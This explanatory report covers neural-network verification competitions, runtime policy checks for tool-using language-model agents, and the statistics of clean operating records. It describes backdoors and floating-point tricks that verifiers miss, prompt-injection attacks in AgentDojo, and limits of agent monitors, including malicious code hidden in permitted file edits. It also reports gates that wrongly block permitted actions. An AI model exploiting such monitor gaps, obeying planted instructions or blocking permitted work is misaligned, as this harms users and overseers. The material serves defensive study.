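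### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, gains none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers run the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Anyone can propose a benchmark, a set of related instances, which enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

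*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks in the competition's regular track. In 2026 the track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances in total, and the number of ranked tools had risen from seven to thirteen.

The winner was alpha-beta-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that has won every year since 2021. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding bad inputs for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write it in two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

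An AI model wrote Vibecheck by combining techniques that other groups had largely worked out and published. The program came within two percentage points of the winner and gave no wrong answers, while the winner gave one. These test results don't prove that Vibecheck's own code is sound.

The 94% depends on which instances the benchmarks include, so it does not estimate how many questions a verifier could settle about networks in general. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark with tiny networks, which tends to raise the figure. However, the people who proposed the image benchmarks often removed questions that a simple method could already settle, leaving harder ones. The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on six benchmarks.

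| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Score steering advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT | Label small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| NN4Sys | Make predictions for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
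| CIFAR-100 | Label small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 | Label large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, and the winning tool proved all 18 properties tested on it, though some let only a single pixel vary. The same tool failed on 77 of the 200 questions about vision transformers (ViT), which have only about 70,000 parameters. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines fit such products less well than a ReLU.

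These transformers are also much simpler than deployed ones. To make them verifiable, the alpha-beta-CROWN team limited them to two or three layers and replaced one of the usual normalisation steps. The transformers label only about 60% of test photographs correctly. The property being verified is that a photograph's label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

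A tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 cases. It may be right, but this benchmark could hardly have exposed false proofs, because its designers had removed almost every photograph for which they could find a bad input. A program that always answered "proved" would also get full marks. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

### Databases and chatbots

NN4Sys is the benchmark closest to the database components described earlier. Two of its eleven networks predict where a record is stored, four estimate how many rows a query will return, and five choose the quality of a video stream. The specification for the two index networks is a list of paired intervals, and every key in the first interval of a pair must lead to a predicted position in the second. The other networks also have limits on their error, and they must give a larger output for a larger input.

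Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194 properties and Vibecheck proved 184. Most of the field did far worse, and the tool in fifth place proved 37.

A real learned index has several networks arranged in a tree, and the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers cannot easily handle that switch, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. The proofs therefore cover this substitute rather than the deployed structure. The proof may also add little for an index, because the errors on all stored keys are already known and a verifier adds only coverage of keys that are not stored.

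The two safeNLP networks would act as filters in front of a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the small network classifies a shortened version with 30 numbers. To write a specification, the designers generated paraphrases of a sentence and found the smallest box containing their embeddings. The specification requires the network to give every point in the box the same label.

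In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, the verifier found a point that the network labels wrongly. Some of these points may be harmless, because a point in the box need not be the embedding of any sentence. The proofs for the other 418 boxes don't cover the language model that computes the embeddings. If that model places an unusual paraphrase outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it.

### Training networks for proof

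Developers can make a network easier to verify through certified training, which trains the network to keep a verifier's bounds tight. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way for the 2026 competition and measured their standard accuracy and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image alters the label.

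One network sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories, such as cats and lorries. Its standard accuracy is 83.54%, and its certified accuracy is 66.04%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images proved to be classified correctly even when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. Some of the difference comes from images that the network misclassifies after a change that small. For another 6.58% of the test images, the verification tool alpha-beta-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer.

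A wider version of the network has higher standard accuracy (85.37%) and lower certified accuracy (60.28%), but the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images. If both networks are robust on every image that timed out, the wider one is robust on about 74.6% of images and the narrower one on about 72.6%. These results therefore don't show which network is more robust.

Protection against larger changes reduces accuracy far more. With changes of up to 8/255, the narrower design's standard accuracy falls to 57.19% and its certified accuracy to 35.49%. Across all six networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 questions. The competition used 60 questions about these networks, including 18 of the earlier timeouts, and the winner solved 38 of the 60.

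### Why verifiers give wrong answers

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer in the regular track. A wrong answer is either a false claim that a property holds or a reported violation without a valid bad input. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 wrong answers, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted the bad inputs the tool found. Two established tools, NeuralSAT and nnenum, had 94 and 58.

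Benchmark organisers rarely know the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the input that supposedly breaks the property. They can therefore detect a false proof only if another tool finds an input that breaks the property, and they miss any error that all the tools share.

Two benchmarks use questions with known answers. For the first, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 3-SAT formulas and encoded them as networks, much as in the proof that reachability is NP-complete. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, and SuperSimple got 14 wrong. For the second, the alpha-beta-CROWN team planted bad inputs that the usual search methods rarely find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on this benchmark, and alpha-beta-CROWN gave its only wrong answer there.

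Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about the program that runs, because its proofs usually treat numbers as exact. Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

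Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error in neural network verification. They took an ordinary trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust and efficiently found inputs for which the claim was false. They also designed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

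*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports a broader failure. It tested verifiers on networks with backdoors that depend on the order of operations or the number format used by the machine running them. Every verifier tested missed the number-format backdoor and the hardest of the order-based ones. Some caught an easier order-based backdoor, but only because their own calculations happened to cover the right order. The backdoors were planted deliberately, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, so the risk is greatest when a deployer gets a network from someone it doesn't trust.

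A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by making the bounds wide enough to cover the results of any order of operations. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Jia and Rinard argue that every verifier needs to account for rounding in both its own arithmetic and the network's.

The competition tightened its rules on rounding in 2026. Earlier editions accepted a bad input that broke the specification only within a small tolerance, so "proved" and "violated" could both count as correct for the same question. Now the input must satisfy the pre-condition exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If that output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but the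 result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

Two tools can therefore give contradictory answers and both earn points. In a set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, alpha-beta-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one question received both answers, yet none of the three tools lost points. The correct answer to such a close question may depend on which machine runs the network.

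### Proof certificates

Anyone can check a reported violation, but accepting a "proved" result means trusting many thousands of lines of verifier code. A proof certificate would remove most of the need for that trust. The verifier would list its cases and the inequalities that prove each one, and a much smaller program would check that the cases cover every input and that the inequalities prove each case.

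The certificate for the alarm example has two cases. When x1 is at least x2, the checker confirms that y equals x1 − x2, then adds x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 0 to get y ≤ 1. The second case is the same with the inputs swapped.

The certificate grows with the number of cases, so it can become very long for a hard property. A certificate in exact arithmetic also does not solve the rounding problem. Several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, have published ways to produce and check such certificates. VNN-COMP does not yet require them, and Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal.

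### Controllers in a loop

Most questions in VNN-COMP concern a single run of a network. Another competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category in which the network steers a simulated machine and receives the machine's new state as its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on twelve benchmarks. At each step, each tool calculates a region that contains every state the machine could reach. Any overestimate in one region carries over into the next, so the regions can grow too large to be useful. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand nodes and five hidden layers.

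All four tools proved that a car with a neural cruise control keeps a safe distance when the car ahead suddenly slows down. The safe distance is a fixed margin plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the car's current speed. The proofs cover five seconds and a narrow range of starting speeds.

One benchmark uses VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above another aircraft and is descending towards it. The specification requires a vertical separation of more than 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. None of the tools checked every combination of choices. They assumed either that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

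| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot picks the middle acceleration | Pilot picks the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the verdict depends entirely on the assumption about the pilot. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, and at least 15 seconds remain after the ten steps, so a violation here doesn't mean that they nearly collide.

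Assumptions about timing can also change the result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required position within half a second and keeps it there for the next half second. In their model, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and in that model the pendulum arrives too late.

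A spacecraft-docking benchmark remains unsolved. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated flights satisfy this rule, but verification tools can't prove it because the regions of possible states they calculate grow too large. One tool, JuliaReach, proved an easier version with half the original range of starting speeds.

Training can make controllers easier to verify, as it does with images. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and about 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of inputs. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the controller trained on sets.

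### Parts of language models

In 2026, researchers proved properties of small parts of some language models, chiefly GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) studied attention heads, the units that determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. They used 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that detect such repetitions.

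Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that two attention heads, at the second occurrence of a name in a sentence, still give the most attention to the same position when every number in the sentence's embeddings changes by at most ε. With ε at 0.0005, they proved this for one head in all 60 sentences and for the other in only one sentence. With ε at 0.002, they could not prove it for either head.

These are very small changes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest embedding of a different token. The region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, and the proof covers nothing else a user could type.

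Their results for deeper layers and for the model's final output are also weaker than proofs. The method needs a limit on the error of a linear approximation, and in practice they estimate this limit from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They searched 450 combinations of input and ε for counterexamples and found none. This is good evidence from testing, but the samples could have missed a bad input.

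Researchers often interpret a language model by training a second network to stand in for part of it, because the second network's active nodes are easier to label with human concepts. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved upper limits on how far such a stand-in can differ from GPT-2's own computation when synonyms replace words in a sentence. For one kind of stand-in at layer 1, the limit for any number in the output was typically no more than 1, which is about as much as GPT-2's own values change under the same substitutions. The match was worse in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bounds lowered its limit by about 90%. Ladner and Althoff also report limits for larger open models.

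The verifier handles one layer at a time because existing tools do not scale to the full GPT-2 model. The region at each layer comes from the values that a set of altered sentences produces there, rather than from a proven region carried through from the input. The proofs for the separate layers therefore do not combine into a proof about the full model.

A more powerful verifier would often show that the property people want is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases. Researchers are even further from proving a property for every text up to some length. Agarwal and colleagues argue that such a proof would need a set of texts with a compact description, such as all strings that fit a fixed pattern.

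### From a solved benchmark to a deployed system

A verifier can solve every question in a benchmark without proving that any safety property holds. In 2026, four tools solved all 50 questions in a new set about ACAS Xu networks, and every answer was "violated". Engineers still have to decide whether the violations matter and whether to retrain the network or add a runtime check.

A proof also covers only the network that the verifier checked. Operators retrain database models like ByteDance's as the data change, and each retrained model needs a new proof. Other benchmarks use a different network from the deployed one. For example, the benchmark for YOLO, a widely used system for detecting objects in images, replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one.

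Even a proven property may be narrower than what the user needs. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, and seven tools settled all 62 questions about them. Some of these questions were about whether the prediction stays within a given range when the sensor readings stay within theirs. The answers don't show whether the part will last as long as predicted. Aviation authorities decide separately what evidence they accept.

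The code around the network needs its own checks. If a programmer made the ACAS Xu code pick the highest score instead of the lowest, all 139 proofs would still be valid.

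## Experiments with checks between a decision and its execution

A runtime check at the action boundary can limit what a learned component does even if nobody has proved anything about the component. As with the cap on an agent's payments, any proof covers only the checking code. The open questions are whether the rules are right and how much harmless work they block.

### Shields and fallback controllers

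Control engineers used this arrangement long before language models. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when the complex one is about to do something dangerous. Researchers who train controllers by trial and error call the overriding code a shield.

Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall and chooses an acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared every tenth of a second. The fallback is full braking at 8 metres per second squared. The check must allow a proposed acceleration only if full braking could still stop the car in time after the next tenth of a second, and otherwise brake at once. For example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 26 metres from the wall, and the controller proposes the maximum acceleration. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so a check of only the current state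 would allow the proposal. A tenth of a second later, the car would have 24 metres left and need 25.8 to stop.

The proof is by induction. The car starts in a state from which braking is enough to avoid the wall. Every proposal that passes the check leads to another such state, and every proposal that fails triggers the brakes, so the car never hits the wall, whatever the network proposes. The guarantee holds only if the fallback can keep the system safe starting from any state the check lets it enter, which depends on a correct model of the car. If a wet road limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, stopping takes 40 metres and the guarantee no longer holds.

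For a language-model agent, the fallback is usually to do nothing. Refusing a payment is normally safe, but refusing to book a new flight may not be if the agent has already cancelled the old one.

### A refund rule, step by step

Take a shop whose rule is that no refund above $100 goes out without a verified order.

1. The model proposes a call to the refund function for order 4471 and $140. The program holds the call.
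2. The check collects the facts it needs. The amount is in the call, and the order's status comes from the shop's database.
3. The check applies the rule. The amount is over $100, and the database shows no verification for order 4471.
4. The verdict is to block, so the refund function never runs.
5. The program sends the model an error message that names the rule. The agent can verify the order and try again, or hand the customer to an employee.

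The second step determines how useful the check is. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a check that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the model writes that the customer has approved a refund, the check ignores that statement. Each approval also covers only one attempt, so an agent that fails and retries needs a new approval.

Two rules that sound alike in English can treat missing facts differently. If the database has no entry, "block unless the order is verified" stops the refund, while "block if the order is marked unverified" lets it through. NOMOS recommends the first form for approvals.

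The facts behind a decision must also still be true when the write happens. An agent may read that a data snapshot has passed validation, then publish it after another process has marked it as failed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested remedies on sixteen kinds of operation in a PostgreSQL database. When they forced a change between the check and the write, a separate check beforehand allowed unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same as no check. Blocking the write whenever the record's version number had changed stopped every unsafe write, but also blocked the action in 80% of the trials where the change was harmless. Putting the condition ("validated and not yet published") into the write command stopped every unsafe write and blocked none of the harmless cases.

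### Rules that depend on history

The refund rule lets an agent pay $80 twice on the same unverified order. A better rule adds up all refunds on the order, including the proposed one, and blocks the call if the total exceeds $100 and the order is unverified. The first $80 refund passes, but an identical second call fails because the total would be $160. To compute the total, the check needs the trace as well as the call.

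*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. One rule allows an agent to export data only if someone has consented within the past 24 hours, so the same export passes 12 hours after the consent but fails 48 hours after it.

Other rules concern where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that keeps a graph linking every message, tool call and result to whatever it may depend on. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and confidential data, even if the dependence passes through many steps.

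Coding agents are harder to monitor because they run shell commands, and the text of a command may not reveal its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records which files and network addresses it touches, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows all of them. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and issues the same upload command again. Copying the inventory also transfers its "sensitive" label to the report file, so Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. The labeling is cautious, so a script that reads one file and then writes another passes on the first file's label even if it copied nothing.

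### What each design guarantees

The simplest design is a set of hand-written checks, or gates. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four for an airline's service agent. One blocks a cancellation unless the booking qualifies under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown. AgentSpec, an earlier system that several of these papers use for comparison, provides a small language for writing rules, each of which names a triggering action and the conditions to check.

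*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a plan as a small program before it acts. The verification tool Dafny then checks that every path through the plan obeys the policy. For example, Dafny rejects a cancellation plan that checks the booking's age but not whether flights have already been flown, and the model has to repair the plan. Checking the whole plan also allows the policy to require later actions, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a check on single calls cannot enforce. Because the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each call.

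| Design | Guarantee | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written gates | A gate blocks a call whenever its condition fails | The researchers |
| AgentSpec | Rules have an exact meaning | People or a language model |
| NOMOS | Each rule is free of a listed set of defects | A language model, from the written policy and a list of conditions that people prepare |
| FORGE | No action that the policy denies takes effect | People or a language model |
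| Soteria | Every path through a fully verified plan obeys the policy, and the monitor blocks departures from the policy | A language model, then people who correct and complete the rules |
| Tether | Seven safety properties hold after any sequence of actions the policy allows | The researchers, with a language model's help |

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts and dependencies are accurate. The guarantee does not cover agent code that writes directly to a network connection. Soteria's plan proofs assume that the tools behave as described.

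Tether's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its seven properties hold for sequences of actions of any length. One property is that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. The proofs cover abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", and the developers rely on testing to show that Tether translates real commands into these actions correctly.

### Violations and completed tasks

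Four of the experiments use the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks with a written company policy. Its booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids.

| Check | Agent's model | Tasks completed without the check | Tasks completed with it | Violations without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written gates | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% | No count |
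| Hand-written gates | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% | No count |
| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% | 66.3% and 2.6% of changes |
| FORGE | Average of three models | 74.7% | 81.5% | No count |
| AgentSpec | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 62% | 11 and 7 |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 88% | 11 and 0 |

The experiments used different models and simulated customers, so the table doesn't rank the designs. The AgentSpec figures come from He and colleagues, who tested AgentSpec as a rival to their own system.

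Blocking actions can raise the number of completed tasks because the benchmark scores the final state of the booking database. A forbidden cancellation corrupts that state, and the task fails. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left the database wrong without an error message. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change could have been due to chance. A second run with three times as many trials gave almost the same overall gain, but the GPT-5.2 result has no such replication.

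The benefit of gates disappears when the tools themselves reject forbidden requests. On eight tasks from the benchmark's retail part, where many tools do this, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error in one gate, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, since using the rules that NOMOS enforces would be circular. In the airline tasks, the agent made only a third as many changes under NOMOS, so part of the improvement comes from making fewer changes. In the retail tasks, it made nearly as many changes as before (582, compared with 611), while violations fell from 188 to 40. The retail success rate stayed about the same, at 50.2% compared with 52.4% before.

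Soteria's result of zero violations is weaker evidence, because its monitor enforces the same specifications that define a violation. The completion rates are better evidence of the value of a verified plan. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, planning and verification without the monitor still left 12 violations, and adding the monitor raised completion from 54% to 60%. Planning also raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. On 43 longer tasks with files and documents, Opus completed 30.2% without any check and 18.6% with Soteria, although only 11.6% of the unchecked runs were both complete and free of violations.

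Palumbo and colleagues counted violations in a different system, in which five cooperating agents look up drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorized lookups in 15 trials without FORGE. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 final answers were still correct. After each refusal, the agent obtained the missing approval and tried again. However, an agent does not always recover from a refusal. In all five attempts at one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent repeated the blocked request until the trial failed.

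### How often checks block harmless actions

Reddy and colleagues looked for false blocks, which are refusals of actions that the policy allows, by comparing each refused call with the benchmark's reference solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct. The gate for baggage charges made 2 correct refusals and 40 wrong ones, and the agent completed slightly more tasks without it. Both gates are short, deterministic code, and the researchers found the difference in accuracy only by auditing the refusals.

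Restrictive rules interfere most with legitimate work when it resembles an attack. AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents against text planted in emails, files and web pages to redirect them. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. One of its rules allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it also blocks payment of a genuine bill if the account number appears only in the bill. On tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, a stricter version of one rule reduced executed attacks from 15 in 105 to none, and completion of harmless tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

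Palumbo and colleagues measured the same trade-off with GPT-4o across all of AgentDojo. Their baseline agent, which received repeated reminders of the user's request, completed 83.7% of harmless tasks, and 14.1% of attacks against it succeeded. With a policy on the origin of each action's target, the agent completed 62.5% of harmless tasks and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. With a stricter policy, which forbids any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the context, the figures were 33.2% and 0.6%. Compared with the first policy, the stricter one reduced task completion by nearly half but lowered the attack success rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

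Tether's developers replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 (4.7%) of the 1,590 harmless ones. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file that the task did not mention, and in 17 a broad search had opened a sensitive file. A language-model monitor, Claude Code's Auto Mode, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When it also received the text of Tether's policy, it blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether, but caught only 89.2% of the harmful ones.

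These figures cover only runs whose actions Tether can model. The developers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so 4.7% may be optimistic for new tasks. Because the test replayed old runs, it did not measure task completion.

When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false blocks can produce far more false blocks than correct ones. If one run in a thousand is an attack, a monitor that blocks every attack and 4.7% of harmless runs will block about 47 harmless runs for each attack.

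### The replay study of October 2026

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well generic rules work without being tailored to a company or task. They wrote five rules, which require prior approval for deleting things, removing protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. They then used an existing monitor, MonPoly, to check recorded runs from public benchmarks, without running any agent.

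In AgentDojo's GPT-4o recordings, at least one rule fired in 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The rules fired on 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, in which individually harmless calls add up to harm. On R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe by people, they fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice, which leaves no sign in the sequence of actions.

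The totals combine tasks with very different results. In banking, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because both kinds of run move money. In travel, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the generic rules can select runs for a person to review but should not block actions automatically.

They attribute the false alarms to the recordings rather than to the logic. Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. With no approvals on record, the rule "a payment needs an earlier approval" flags every payment, and a list of keywords would work equally well. Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked correctness proof, gave the same verdicts on STAC as MonPoly, so a fault in the monitoring software is an unlikely explanation.

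In STAC, an approval came before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 cases, but approvals are more common in other recordings. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the agent must ask customers to confirm changes, and 52.5% of 1,980 recordings contain an approval before the first change. τ-bench has no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

One refined rule uses a little more history and flags a payment only if the recipient's account number has not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced false alarms in banking from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across recordings from many models, it removed false alarms from 75 of 700 harmless banking runs and added none.

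The history must be trustworthy, because outside text can imitate an account record. Kekatos and colleagues therefore added the condition that an account number counts as known only if a lookup by the agent returned it. This condition changed no verdicts on the original recordings, and its value shows only in tests with forged records.

They therefore propose that a trace record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data, the identifier of any approval, and the state before and after the action. They could test their time-limited rules only on logs they had written themselves, because none of the three attack benchmarks records real times.

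In the replay, a rule fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. A replay can't show whether a live agent would have reacted to a block by trying something else.

### Rules compiled from written policies

The main objection to runtime checks is that they enforce a wrong or incomplete rule exactly as written. This is more pressing because companies would like language models to turn their long policy documents into code. Yu and colleagues report that AgentSpec's developers tested model-written rules for robots and similar agents and found a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Nearly everything the rules flagged was a real problem, but they missed almost three problems in ten.

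NOMOS is the most detailed study of what goes wrong when a policy is turned into rules. Its compiler splits the policy into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each clause in five separate passes. Ordinary code then checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and keeps only rules that most of the passes agree on. Defects would have stopped 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for retail from working properly. After repairs, voting and the removal of duplicates, 10 rules remained for the airline and 5 for retail.

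One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have passed the first step. The compiler found the deadlock and exempted the two tools. Because it examines rules one at a time, it would miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tools needed to satisfy the other.

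Other errors can be found only with data. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

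Replay is good at exposing rules that block too much, but it can't expose a missing rule, because a missing rule never fires. Of the 40 retail violations that remained under NOMOS, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. The rules the researchers used to measure violations initially had gaps in the same two places, and filling those gaps raised the measured violation rate under NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9%. In the PostgreSQL experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the best check stopped every unsafe write that its written condition covered, but none of five additional hazards outside that condition.

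The policy may be ambiguous. τ²-bench requires customers to confirm changes but does not make clear whether one "yes" covers several changes announced together. The unchecked airline agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8% if one confirmation can cover a batch. NOMOS reduced the rate to 2.6% on either reading, but a company would have to decide which reading to enforce.

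Formal tools can catch some of these mistakes before deployment. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes rules, and a solver searches for any situation in which they would violate a fixed safety requirement. Administrators then confirm the rules. The solver can only test requirements that somebody has written, and during operation a language model still supplies some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Palumbo and colleagues likewise give no guarantee that a policy is translated correctly into FORGE's rules. They recommend checking that every clause of the policy has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy's text.

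The objection is therefore sound, but it applies to one rule at a time. The baggage gate made the same mistake whenever the same situation arose, so an audit could find it and a programmer could correct it. Replacing the rules with a language model's judgement introduces errors that are harder to identify. When Yu and colleagues asked a strong model to judge 160 changes, it disagreed with their measuring rules on 77 of them, and the recorded facts showed that the model was wrong in 30 of those cases.

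Rules of this kind cannot catch some harm because of the specification gap. A coding agent can write malicious code into a file it has permission to edit, and the files and network addresses involved look the same as in honest work. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make.

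## What operating records and incident investigations show

When neither a proof nor a runtime check covers an action, a deployer usually relies on experience. If the system has run for months without a problem, it seems safe to let it continue, perhaps with more freedom. How much a clean record proves depends mainly on its length and is simple to calculate.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

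Suppose every run of a system fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record is unlikely, so a long clean record is evidence that p is small. By the usual convention, statisticians reject every value of p that would give the record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

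(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, a deployer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

If an agent has performed 10,000 actions without a failure, its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At a million actions a day, it could still fail up to 300 times a day, though the record is also consistent with an agent that never fails. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the deployer would need a record of three million actions without a failure.

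This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that somebody would have noticed a failure. If the 10,000 actions were 100 repetitions of the same 100 tasks, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent runs, which would raise the limit to 3%.

Retraining a learned component produces a new version with no operating record. The old version's record applies to it only if the deployer has some other reason to think that both versions behave alike.

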